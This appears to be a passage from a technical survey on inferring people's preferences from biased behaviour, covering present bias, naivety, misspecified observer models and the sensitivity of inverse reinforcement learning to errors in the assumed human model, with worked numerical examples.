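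Many economists cited Fang and Wang's paper for its proof that such restrictions identify all the parameters for almost all data sets. Abbring and Daljord (2019) showed in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* that the proof fails. Fang and Wang had more equations than unknowns, and inferred from this that only the true parameters could satisfy all the equations.

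A toy example from the comment shows the mistake. Suppose a model has two unknowns, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and predicts that three measurements will each equal $a_1 + a_2$, which gives three equations in two unknowns. For almost any three numbers, no values of $a_1$ and $a_2$ fit, because the numbers aren't equal. But the model always produces three equal numbers, and infinitely many pairs fit those. Fang and Wang's theorem allowed exceptions for a negligible share of all conceivable data sets, and every data set their model can produce falls within that share. Similarly, three bonuses that all measure $b\delta$ would seem to be enough to determine $b$ and $\delta$, but would give only their product.

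The comment invalidates the proof but doesn't show that the parameters are unidentifiable. In their later paper, Abbring and colleagues say their results confirm identification for a related model, and possibly for Fang and Wang's model as well. Chan used the related model in 2017 to study present bias in decisions about welfare benefits.

### Margarine and imprecise estimates

Even when only one pair of $b$ and $\delta$ fits perfect data, an economist with a finite sample may be unable to find it. For a member with $b = 0.8$ and a monthly $\delta$ of 0.95, the 4-unit bonus raises her log-odds by 3.04 if the gym pays it in one month and by 2.89 if it pays in two. If the economist measures the first response exactly but the second 5 per cent too low, the estimates are $\delta = 0.90$ and $b = 0.84$. If the second measurement is 5 per cent too high, they are about 1.00 and 0.76. The product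 of $b$ and $\delta$ is 0.76 in both cases, but over a year the first $\delta$ reduces the weight of a reward by about 70 per cent and the second by only 3 per cent.

Abbring and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of their three-period model, where they could estimate the product precisely but not its two parts. They report the same for American households' purchases of margarine. Their exclusion restriction uses the price of a rival brand, which shouldn't affect how much someone enjoys the brand she buys today. That price may still affect her choice if she tends to stick with the brand she bought last, because today's prices help to predict what she will give up later by becoming loyal to this one. With 30 combinations of prices and four possible loyalties, they had 3,400 usable comparisons, though two are enough in principle.

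The posted version of the paper omits the estimates of $b$ and $\delta$, which rest on proprietary data. In an earlier analysis of the same purchases, Daljord, Dubé and Kong assumed consistent discounting and put $\delta$ at 0.41 per week. Taken literally, shoppers give a benefit four weeks away about 3 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Few people are so impatient about anything important. Perhaps shoppers hardly think ahead when they choose margarine, in which case the figure is weak evidence of how they would trade off their health or savings.

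### Offers of commitment

Abbring and colleagues conclude that economists should look more directly for preference reversals, which exclusion restrictions detect only indirectly, through long chains of expected choices. In Richard Thaler's example, a person prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but not one apple in a year to two a day later. Even this reversal is not conclusive evidence of time inconsistency, because she may be hungrier today than she expects to be in a year. The economist has to assume that her taste for apples is the same on all four dates.

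A sophisticated person may also accept restrictions on her own future choices, so offering them can distinguish people who make the same ordinary choices. Suppose the gym offers only a binding membership, which commits the buyer to exercise. At the start, a sophisticated Ann values it at $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, while Carol values it at $-1 - 0.5 + 0 = -1.5$. With $\beta = 1$, Ann accepts 73 per cent of the time and Carol 18 per cent, although they behaved identically when the membership was optional.

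The offer is less useful with naive planners. The naive Ann already expects to exercise, so a binding membership is worth as much to her as an ordinary one. Beth values the binding membership at 0.5, so she would accept it 62 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for Ann. The observer would need many more offers to tell them apart. In 2020, Abbring and colleagues knew of no study that had formally used demand for commitment to identify a model of this kind.

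### Naive people who predict themselves correctly

Naivety is a mistake about one's own future behaviour, so an observer could also ask people what they expect to do. Economists usually count someone as sophisticated if her predictions are correct, but *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) argues that naive people can predict their behaviour correctly too.

One example is someone who stubbornly underestimates her present bias. She remembers what she did in the past but not exactly how she felt at the time. When she sees that she smoked more than she had expected, she concludes that smoking must do more for her than she thought, for instance by helping her concentrate. She doesn't conclude that she is more biased than she thought.

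In a simple version of their model, suppose the number of cigarettes a woman smokes in a day is the average of how much she needs them that day and how much she believes she usually needs them, minus $10b$ for the future harm. Her average need is 20. Her $b$ is 0.6, but she thinks it is 0.9. If she starts with the right idea of her usual need, she expects to smoke $20 - 9 = 11$ a day but smokes $20 - 6 = 14$. To explain the difference, she raises her estimate of her need, which makes her smoke more, so she raises her estimate again. Her estimate settles at 26. She then expects to smoke $26 - 9 = 17$ a day, and she does smoke $(20 + 26)/2 - 6 = 17$.

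Her prediction is now perfect, although she is as naive as before. She smokes more than a sophisticated woman with the same bias, who would smoke 14. An observer who accepted her account of how much she needs cigarettes would calculate her $b$ from $26 - 10b = 17$ and get 0.9, the same wrong value she believes.

A change in incentives would expose the mistake. If the future harm doubled, she would expect to smoke 9 fewer cigarettes a day but would at first cut down by only 6. The observer could infer her true $b$ from what she does and her imagined $b$ from what she predicts. Moving her to an unfamiliar situation could also expose the mistake, because in the model she forecasts well only where she has had time to build up the false explanation. A smoker may correctly predict that she will keep smoking through a stressful period at work but wrongly expect to quit afterwards.

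Naivety can hide the bias from someone who watches only behaviour. Heidhues and colleagues describe a person who keeps putting off work and concludes that she is usually very busy. On an ordinary day she thinks she is less busy than usual, so she does a reasonable amount of work. Under some conditions she acts exactly like a time-consistent person who knows how busy she is. They present this only as a possibility, and under other conditions the same mistake makes her do too much work early.

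The evidence for these ideas is still indirect. Heidhues and colleagues point to a 2022 study of payday-loan borrowers by Allcott and others. Among experienced borrowers, the estimated $b$ seems to have risen towards the $b$ they expect to have. If they had learned the truth about themselves, the expected $b$ should instead have fallen towards the real one. The borrowers also mispredicted how they would respond to a change in incentives, as the model implies. But no study has yet tested directly whether people who predict their own behaviour correctly are sophisticated or only appear to be.

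## Simulated tests with the right bias, a similar bias and the wrong bias

In the last section, the observer knew exactly how the person plans. Suppose instead that the bias catalogue doesn't include her way of planning. The observer can't conclude that every listed planner is wrong, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the listed combinations of planner and reward. As evidence builds up, the observer becomes more confident in whichever combination best predicts her actions.

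### The closest wrong answer

A woman who is indifferent to coffee goes into a café on 70 per cent of mornings because a friend works there. An observer who doesn't know about the friend starts by treating three possibilities as equally likely: she is indifferent to coffee and goes in 50 per cent of the time, quite likes it and goes in 60 per cent of the time, or loves it and goes in 90 per cent of the time. After 70 visits in 100 mornings, the observer considers a mild liking about 430 times as likely as indifference and 540,000 times as likely as love. The observer wrongly favours a mild liking over indifference because, without the friend, indifference predicts only 50 visits.

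The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how badly a candidate predicts. If $p$ gives the true probabilities of her actions and $q$ gives the candidate's, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

After $n$ independent observations, the odds of candidate 1 over candidate 2 are multiplied by roughly $\exp\big(n\,[D(p\|q_2)-D(p\|q_1)]\big)$. In the café example the divergence is 0.02 for a mild liking, 0.08 for indifference and 0.15 for love. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) shows that, for a finite list of candidates, nearly all the probability ends up on the one closest to the truth, as long as there is a single closest candidate and every candidate starts with some probability. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar result for infinitely many candidates.

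The observer cannot tell from the answer that the list was wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the method still produces a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the aim of the task, and concludes that no number of demonstrations removes the resulting error. Some errors are mild, however. If the observer's only mistake is to assume $\beta = 1$ for someone whose $\beta$ is 2, the inferred rewards are all double their true values, but their ranking is unchanged.

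Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* compares the problem to fitting a straight line to a curve. On the curve $y = x^2$, the best line between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1, and the best line between 4 and 5 has a slope of 9. Extra points from the same stretch only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong slope. Steinhardt proposes trusting an inferred value only if it predicts well in many situations, including ones that someone has deliberately changed. For the café-goer, the friend's day off would be a good test.

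### Good predictions from the wrong goal

Steinhardt and Evans describe how an observer can predict someone's behaviour well and still infer the wrong goal, because it is mistaken about what she can do, what she knows or how far ahead she plans.

If the observer wrongly thinks a person could have done something, it may infer that she strongly prefers not to do it. The observer also has to decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If the software that labels the video treats the blow as a choice, the observer will take it as evidence of what the pilot wants.

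Missing information also makes goals hard to infer. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Someone who keeps forgetting her passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them. Adding false beliefs to the set of modeled biases doesn't easily fix the password case, because people forget some passwords and remember others.

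Long-term plans are hard to infer partly because companies often have only brief records of many people. If half of a gym's members turn up every Monday, the same half may be coming each week, or each member may be coming every other week. Longer records have gaps too. A website might record that a student reads course notes most days, but not that she passes the exam and gets an internship.

In the earlier example, a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model with the wrong goal can be right 99 per cent of the time, but it would fail if a short cut to the goal appeared, because it would predict that she carries on with the task. A model with the right goal might still do better overall by predicting finer details, such as which notes a student rereads before an exam. Steinhardt and Evans find this argument reasonable but not reassuring. They point out that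 in language modelling, programs that treated text as a simple sequence of words predicted it better than programs built on grammatical trees, although linguistic theory supported the trees. They suggest giving extra weight to predictions that seem closely tied to the goal.

Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the harm, or sure that he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of real and imaginary situations, so it passes Steinhardt's test, but it may still be false. People judge such cases using what they know about addiction, which is hard to turn into a formal assumption. Steinhardt and Evans mention the possibility of relying on the choices people make after long reflection, but they don't develop it.

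### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) tested what happens when the observer is wrong about the options a person chose from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper made it the only one she noticed. An observer who thinks she also considered a cheaper, fuller packet infers that she likes flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

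Freedman and colleagues simulated a person choosing the best available route across a grid with patches of lava, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 2. A robot then inferred her reward function while assuming she had chosen from a different set of routes. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on this inference instead of the one it would have made with the correct set.

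| The observer's set of routes | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Includes the best route but lacks some of hers | 0.04 |
| Includes all of hers and some extra, but she had the best route | −0.04 |
| Includes all of hers and a better one she didn't have | 0.23 |
| Includes a better one she didn't have and lacks some of hers | 2.06 |

A negative loss means the mistake helped. The first two figures are equal and opposite because swapping the two sets turns one kind of mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that such losses cancel out on average. The typical loss was zero in every row. In the last row, a few very large losses account for the average, the largest being 24.7.

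In these severe failures, the observer infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person has only two routes to choose from, both long and full of lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. If every other route on the observer's list is shorter and has less lava, she seems to have sought out lava. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. They drew most of the sets of options at random, but they also tested a realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and this alone caused a loss of 0.67.

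### The gym-goer who misjudged the effort

The gym example shows how a list of real human biases can mislead. A woman who doesn't discount the future would get 10 units of enjoyment from the benefits of exercise. She thinks a workout will take 5 units of effort and the membership costs 1, so she expects to gain $-1-5+10=4$ and buys the membership. At the gym she finds that a workout takes 16 units of effort. Exercising would now leave her with $-16+10=-6$, so she goes home.

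Suppose the observer knows the fee and the true effort, but considers only naive planners who discount by $1/(1+t)$. When she buys and then goes home, the observer infers that her enjoyment is between 27 and 32 (see the table in the section on time inconsistency), which fits her behaviour perfectly. Adding consistent planners who know the true effort wouldn't help, because they would never buy and then skip. The observer concludes that she would have gained at least 11 from the workout and gave in to the temptation to skip it. A helper who acted on this conclusion and got her to exercise would make her 6 units worse off.

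Seeing whether she buys again would help to reveal the error. She now knows how hard exercise is, so she has no reason to buy, whereas a naive planner with an enjoyment of 30 would make the same mistake again. In the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the naive planner buys 73 per cent of the time and the woman who has learned from experience buys 27 per cent of the time. If the observer considers both explanations, each refusal multiplies the odds that she has learned, rather than that she is naive, by 2.7.

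An observer that considers only naive planners would also react to the refusals. If it initially considered enjoyments of 10 and 30 equally likely, it would favour 10 by ten to one after the wasted membership and three refusals. It would treat the original purchase as a slip. It would now correctly advise her to stay at home, though its account of her would still be wrong.

Refusing to buy again doesn't prove that she had misjudged the effort, because a naive planner might also refuse after learning about her own weakness. Offering the binding membership from the last section would distinguish these explanations. A sophisticated planner with an enjoyment of 30 accepts it 73 per cent of the time, while the woman who misjudged the effort values it at −7 and accepts about once in 1,100 offers.

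In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study observers who watch someone still learning what is good for her. If her average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, an observer can give good advice by assuming that her latest choice in each situation is the best one. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to find how much better that choice is than the alternatives. For example, the gym-goer's refusals would show that her enjoyment is below 17, but not that it is 10. If her choices follow the Boltzmann model and her estimates become accurate, an observer can eventually work out the relative rewards from how often she chooses each option.

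### Biases as edits to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared observers with the right model of a bias, a similar model and the wrong model. They used simulated people whose reward functions they had set, because asking real people what they value would have meant guessing which biases affect their answers.

A perfect planner gives each state a value with the Bellman equation:

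$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Chan and colleagues create each bias by changing one part of this equation, with a number that sets how strong the bias is.

| Part of the equation | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | Boltzmann noise | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | She raises each probability to the power $n$ and rescales |
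| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | She overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Large gains and losses feel less than proportionally large, and losses have a separate weight |
| Sum of rewards | Extremal bias | She cares about the best moment more than the total |
| Discounting | Steep discounting | $\gamma$ is smaller |
| Discounting | Short horizon | She counts only the next $h$ steps |
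| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | $(r+V)/(1+kV)$ replaces $r+\gamma V$ |

For example, if an action works 80 per cent of the time and $n$ is 2, she thinks it works 94 per cent of the time.

The first test used 20 random worlds, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer was given the person's bias and its strength, watched up to 30 steps, and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Chan and colleagues scored it by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and an observer that gave all 64 functions equal probability would score 4.16.

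### When a bias makes a goal easier to infer

With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer did better than with a perfect planner. Optimism helped most, followed by the illusion of control and Boltzmann noise. The best setting for the illusion of control, $n = 0.1$, reverses the illusion, so that a person thinks an action with an 80 per cent chance of success works only 53 per cent of the time. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The comparison also slightly favours the biases, because Chan and colleagues picked the best of several strengths for each bias, while the perfect planner had only one version.

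The second test, on a slippery five-by-five grid with holes and two rewards, gave similar results. Biased behaviour can be more informative because a perfect planner often does the same thing whatever she wants. In one layout of the grid, a perfect planner walks round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 0 or 1. A person who plans five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1, so her route shows whether it is worth anything.

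Chan and colleagues also prove that the advantage can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one action is worth $\theta$, a positive whole number, and the other is worth 0. A perfect planner always picks the first, so an observer learns nothing about $\theta$. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann planner picks it 73 per cent of the time if $\theta$ is 1 and 88 per cent if it is 2. The proof assumes that the observer knows these probabilities exactly. With real data the advantage would shrink quickly, because the planner makes a mistake only about once in 22,000 choices when $\theta$ is 10 and once in 60,000 when it is 11.

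The third test was a driving simulation in which a driver tried to merge between two slower cars. The observer knew how many steps ahead the driver planned and had to infer how much she cared about keeping to her target speed, choosing from four possible values. A second method estimated all the weights in her reward function, and Chan and colleagues compared these estimates with the true weights.

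| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained | Similarity to true weights | Return from acting on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The best possible score in the last two columns is 1. Guessing evenly among the four values would give a log loss of 1.386. The observer's log loss was close to that for the driver who planned seven steps ahead, so it learned almost nothing from her, because she merged between the cars whatever her reward function was. When the driver planned only three or five steps ahead, she left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her.

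The observer still learned only a little from the short-sighted drivers. A log loss of 0.69 is what it would get by only sorting the four values into two pairs, and 0.82 by only telling one value apart from the other three. The similarity figures probably overstate the second method's accuracy, because its search began at the true weights. Even so, it moved far from them when the driver had the longest horizon. The estimate at three steps was closest to the true weights, but the one at five steps produced driving with a higher return.

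### Noise-only models and near misses

Chan and colleagues then gave the observer the wrong model, which treated every biased person in the random worlds and the driving simulation as a Boltzmann planner. This hurt inference more than any of the biases did when the observer modelled them correctly, and the results could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. This can happen because log loss is high when the observer is confident and wrong. In the random worlds, an observer that gave the true reward function a probability of one in a thousand would have a log loss of 6.9, compared with 4.16 for learning nothing.

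In the random worlds, this observer had a fixed noise level of $\beta = 10$, which makes mistakes very unlikely under the model. The chance of someone picking an option worth 1 less than the alternative is 27 per cent when $\beta$ is 1, but about one in 22,000 when $\beta$ is 10. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, therefore tested whether estimating the noise level would help. They first had simulated people demonstrate tasks with known rewards, used these demonstrations to set $\beta$, and then inferred unknown rewards.

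Estimating $\beta$ instead of fixing it at 1 improved the inferred rewards for people with steep discounting or extremal bias, but not for optimists. An observer with the correct bias model often did much better. For people with extremely steep discounting ($\gamma = 0.1$), the noise model reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but inferred rewards less accurately than the correct model, because nearly every reward function fitted equally well. Ghosal and colleagues also tried their method on seven real people, who gave demonstrations using slippery controls. Estimating $\beta$ helped there too, but the study didn't identify the participants' biases, so it couldn't compare the method with a correct model of them.

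In Chan and colleagues' tests, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often beat the noise-only observer by a wide margin. An observer that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, treating a short horizon as steep discounting or the reverse, also did better than the noise-only observer.

The fork example from the section on limited planning suggests why. A woman with a horizon of three steps takes the road to a reward of 3 and ignores a reward of 10 that is five steps away. An observer who wrongly thinks she discounts with $\gamma = 0.5$ infers that the far reward is below 24, which is true. An observer who thinks she looks all the way ahead wrongly infers that it is below 3. If the far reward were 30, both would be wrong, so a similar bias isn't always a safe substitute for the right one. Chan and colleagues accept that an observer needs a precise model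 to learn more from a biased person than from a perfect planner.

Chan and colleagues simulated all of their demonstrators and gave each one a single bias of constant strength. Their tests show how much an observer could gain from the right model, but not whether anyone can write such a model for a real person. They suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, and say user studies would be needed to find out how to exploit this.

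### A hyperbolic planner who never changes her mind

The study's version of hyperbolic discounting needs a separate check, because it discounts by value instead of delay. Each step back in time turns a future value of $V$ into $V/(1+kV)$, so a single reward $R$ that is $T$ steps away is worth

$$V=\frac{R}{1+kRT},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{1}{V}=\frac{1}{R}+kT$$

This is a hyperbola, but it doesn't produce the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting is known for. Delaying two rewards by the same number of steps adds the same amount to $1/V$ for both, so their ranking doesn't change. With $k = 1$, this planner takes 100 dollars today over 110 dollars tomorrow and makes the same choice when both payments are 30 days further off, whereas the hyperbolic discounter in the section on time inconsistency changed her choice.

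If this planner's enjoyment is 30 and her effort is 16, she values exercising once at the gym at $(-16+30)/(1+30)=0.45$, and would do it if she were already a member. But buying a membership is worth $(-1+0.45)/(1+0.45)=-0.38$, so she stays at home. Whatever her enjoyment, she never buys a membership and then skips the gym, because the value she gives to being there already reflects what she will do. Chan and colleagues' results for hyperbolic discounting therefore don't show how well an observer can infer goals from broken plans.

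The formula comes from a model that William Alexander and Joshua Brown published in 2010. *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2010) tested that model on a choice between a small early reward and a large late one, with a chance beforehand to rule out the small one. Pigeons sometimes rule out the small reward even though they would take it if it were still available. The model never ruled it out, and the paper shows that no model of this kind can do so if discounting always preserves the order of two values.

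Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, reply that a small change would let their model do this. The original formula divides $V$ in the denominator by the reward expected over the whole trial. In unpublished simulations, they divided by the remaining reward instead, and the model ruled out the small reward. Chan and colleagues' version leaves out this scaling, so it discounts large rewards much more steeply than small ones. With $k = 1$, a reward of 100 loses 99 per cent of its value in one step, while a reward of 1 loses half.

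Zarr and colleagues also compared the formulas with 25 people's choices between money now and hypothetical payments over several years, often three payments of 1,000 dollars each. The choices were noisy, but a model that discounts each payment by its own delay generally fitted them better than Alexander and Brown's formula.

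## How much error in the human model can be tolerated

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer that assumed roughly the right bias often did better than one that allowed only for noise. No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model generally leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. Two groups have studied this mathematically, and their results seem to conflict. One proved that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward shrinks along with the error in the model. The other proved that a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can ruin the inference.

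### A small quirk in the wrong place

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study an observer that describes the reward function with a few parameters $\theta$ and picks the values that make the observed actions most probable. They measure the error in the observer's model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$.

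Their first theorem is negative and applies to continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every state and for whom each observed action is the most likely one. Yet the squared distance between that person's true parameters and the inferred ones is more than half the largest possible.

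Suppose an observer assumes that people set their thermostats to roughly the temperature they like, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The assumption is correct except that people who like 16 degrees are slightly drawn to exactly 24. In a band around 24 that is one millionth of a degree wide, their probability density is 1 per degree, so they choose a setting in that band one time in a million. The divergence between their assumed and actual behavior is only about 0.00003. Yet their probability density is highest at 24, because a normal distribution with this spread never has a density above 0.4. An observer who sees a single setting of 24 infers that the person likes 24 degrees, while someone who knew about the quirk would infer 16.

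Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. The quirk has to coincide exactly with the observed behavior, and the person must hardly ever behave that way. If the observer saw many ordinary settings, the estimate would be about 16.00001. The example also requires a continuous dial. If the dial had only the 11 whole degrees from 15 to 25, she would have to choose 24 at least one time in 11 for it to be her most likely setting, and the observer's model would then be badly wrong.

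### A limit on the reward error

The second theorem is positive:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$, averaged over the data she might produce. The right side is the divergence between what she does and what the model predicts for someone with her true reward, averaged over the states she visits. Errors in the model about states she never reaches or rewards she doesn't have therefore don't increase the right side.

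The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least $c$. The more sharply the curve bends, the more precisely an action identifies the parameter's value.

For example, a woman decides each day whether to do a chore that takes 9 units of effort and brings a benefit of 11 the next day. Her discount factor is 0.9 and $\beta = 1$, so the chore is worth $0.9 \times 11 - 9 = 0.9$ to her and she does it on 71 per cent of days. An observer who knows the effort but wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers a benefit of 10.88, which is 0.12 too low. If the observer considers benefits from 5 to 15, then $2/c$ is about 257 and the divergence is 0.0012, so the theorem guarantees an error of less than 0.6.

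If the observer considers benefits up to 30, however, $2/c$ rises above 200 million and the guarantee is useless. People with benefits of 29 and 30 both do the chore practically every day, so their behaviour hardly distinguishes them. This makes the benefits of reliable people hard to infer. Suppose the benefit is 20, so she should skip the chore only once in about 8,100 days, but she forgets it one day in 100. The divergence is only 0.03, yet an observer with the correct discount factor infers a benefit of 15.1.

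With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. The observer's estimate fits her behaviour at least as well as her true parameters do, so the difference in fit is no larger than the divergence at the true parameters. Log-concavity makes the fit worsen by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance from the estimate, which limits how far the true parameters can be from it. Hong and colleagues assume that both policies are log-concave, but this proof requires log-concavity only of the observer's model, which a researcher can check.

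Log-concavity fails if an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a small grid that works like this. A person can take the road north, which leads to a café worth $\theta$ and a library worth $10-\theta$, or the road east, which leads to a cinema worth 6. She should go north if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6. When the observer sees her go north, $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 10$ fit equally well, and the slightest error in the model can lead the observer to infer the wrong value. Strong log-concavity also fails when a parameter has no effect on behaviour. The woman at the fork who looked only three steps ahead ignored a reward five steps away, so the curve for that reward is flat and $c$ is zero.

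For two kinds of bias, Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence itself:

$$D\le\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P\quad\text{(wrong dynamics)}\qquad D\le\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|\quad\text{(wrong discount factor)}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. $\Delta_P$ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the transition probabilities she believes in and those the observer assumes. $\gamma^*$ is her discount factor and $\tilde\gamma$ is the assumed one. Both limits shrink to zero as the bias does, but they are very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the second formula only guarantees that the divergence is below 500. Even a model that gave every action she takes a probability of 1 in 1,000 would have a divergence of at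 most 6.9.

### Grids, a moon landing and ten players

Hong and colleagues measured the errors in simulations. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal with an unknown reward or settle for a nearer spot worth 1. Lava blocked part of the way, and 30 per cent of steps went in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of a wrong step, and others discounted too steeply, while the observer assumed they did neither. The error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence. The divergence also predicted this error better than the size of the bias, because the same mistaken belief changed behaviour more in one grid than in the others.

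The results were similar in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed or were still learning the game. The learners were networks whose training had ended early, so each kept a fixed policy while the observer watched. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier work on modelling suboptimal people generally assumes such a fixed policy, an assumption Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not make.

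The last test used data from ten people, who played the game with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one network to copy the players' pooled play, and this network served as the demonstrator. The observer's model copied this network with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise played almost optimally. As $\alpha$ rose, the divergence and the reward error both fell.

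This is encouraging, but Hong and colleagues made the better models by mixing in the policy that had generated the data, so at $\alpha = 1$ the model was exactly right. Someone who writes down a bias by hand doesn't have that policy, and a correction that looks sensible might bring the model closer to people's behaviour in some states and further from it in others. The grid and Lunar Lander tests also had only one unknown number each.

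### Ranking plans correctly

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for something different from an inferred reward. They want it to lead to the right decisions. Let $f$ be the observer's model, which turns each reward function into a policy, and let $g$ be the way the person really does this. The observer sees her policy exactly and chooses a reward function $R_h$ that explains it under $f$. The model is robust to this mistake if

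$$f(R_h)=g(R^*)\;\Rightarrow\;R_h\text{ is close enough to }R^*$$

for every possible true reward function $R^*$. Further conditions exclude odd cases, such as behaviour that the observer's model considers impossible.

The 2023 paper defines "close enough" in two ways. The looser definition requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace these definitions with a distance between the reward functions. It is 0 if the two rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if the reward functions are unrelated. To calculate it, they remove differences that can't affect the ranking and scale both functions to the same size. The distance sets an upper limit on how much a helper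 can lose by using the wrong function, as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible results.

By the stricter definition, the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in its noise level, because this only rescales the reward, but no other error. By the looser definition, it tolerates anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. Suppose three lunches are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a woman, who picks the best 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. The observer correctly infers which lunch she likes best but wrongly infers that she likes the other two equally, which matters only if the best one sells out. Even the looser definition does not cover the smoker who wants to quit but gives in on 73 per cent of days. An observer that assumes perfect planning tolerates no error by either definition.

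### The wrong discount factor

The woman with the chore shows why an error in the discount factor can be so harmful. Suppose the observer knows neither her effort nor her benefit $E$. If it correctly assumes a discount factor of 0.9, it can explain her behaviour with any pair of values for which $0.9E$ exceeds the effort by 0.9. It can't tell which pair is right, but this ambiguity does no harm because every such pair makes the chore worth 0.9 to her.

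If the observer assumes 0.91, the pairs must instead satisfy $0.91E - \text{effort} = 0.9$. One of them is a benefit of 200 and an effort of 181.1. At her real discount factor, a chore with those values would be worth $180 - 181.1 = -1.1$, so a helper would advise her not to do it. In general, the inferred pair makes the chore worth

$$0.9-(0.91-0.9)\,E$$

which is negative if the inferred benefit is above 90. If the discount factor were wrong by only 0.001, the inferred benefit would have to be above 900. However small the error, some sufficiently large benefit leads to the wrong advice.

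Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The result holds for every model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping, which includes almost any model with exponential discounting, and for every environment where actions affect what happens next. They note that published estimates of how people discount vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to know the exact value.

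The two errors can cancel, though. If the helper also plans with a discount factor of 0.91, every inferred pair again makes the chore worth 0.9. The errors cancel whenever the helper uses a reward inferred by a Boltzmann observer and plans in the same environment with the same wrong discount factor, because the action she takes most often is also the best one under that reward. But that helper could have copied her most common action instead. If the environment changes, the ambiguity can lead to bad advice even when the discount factor is right.

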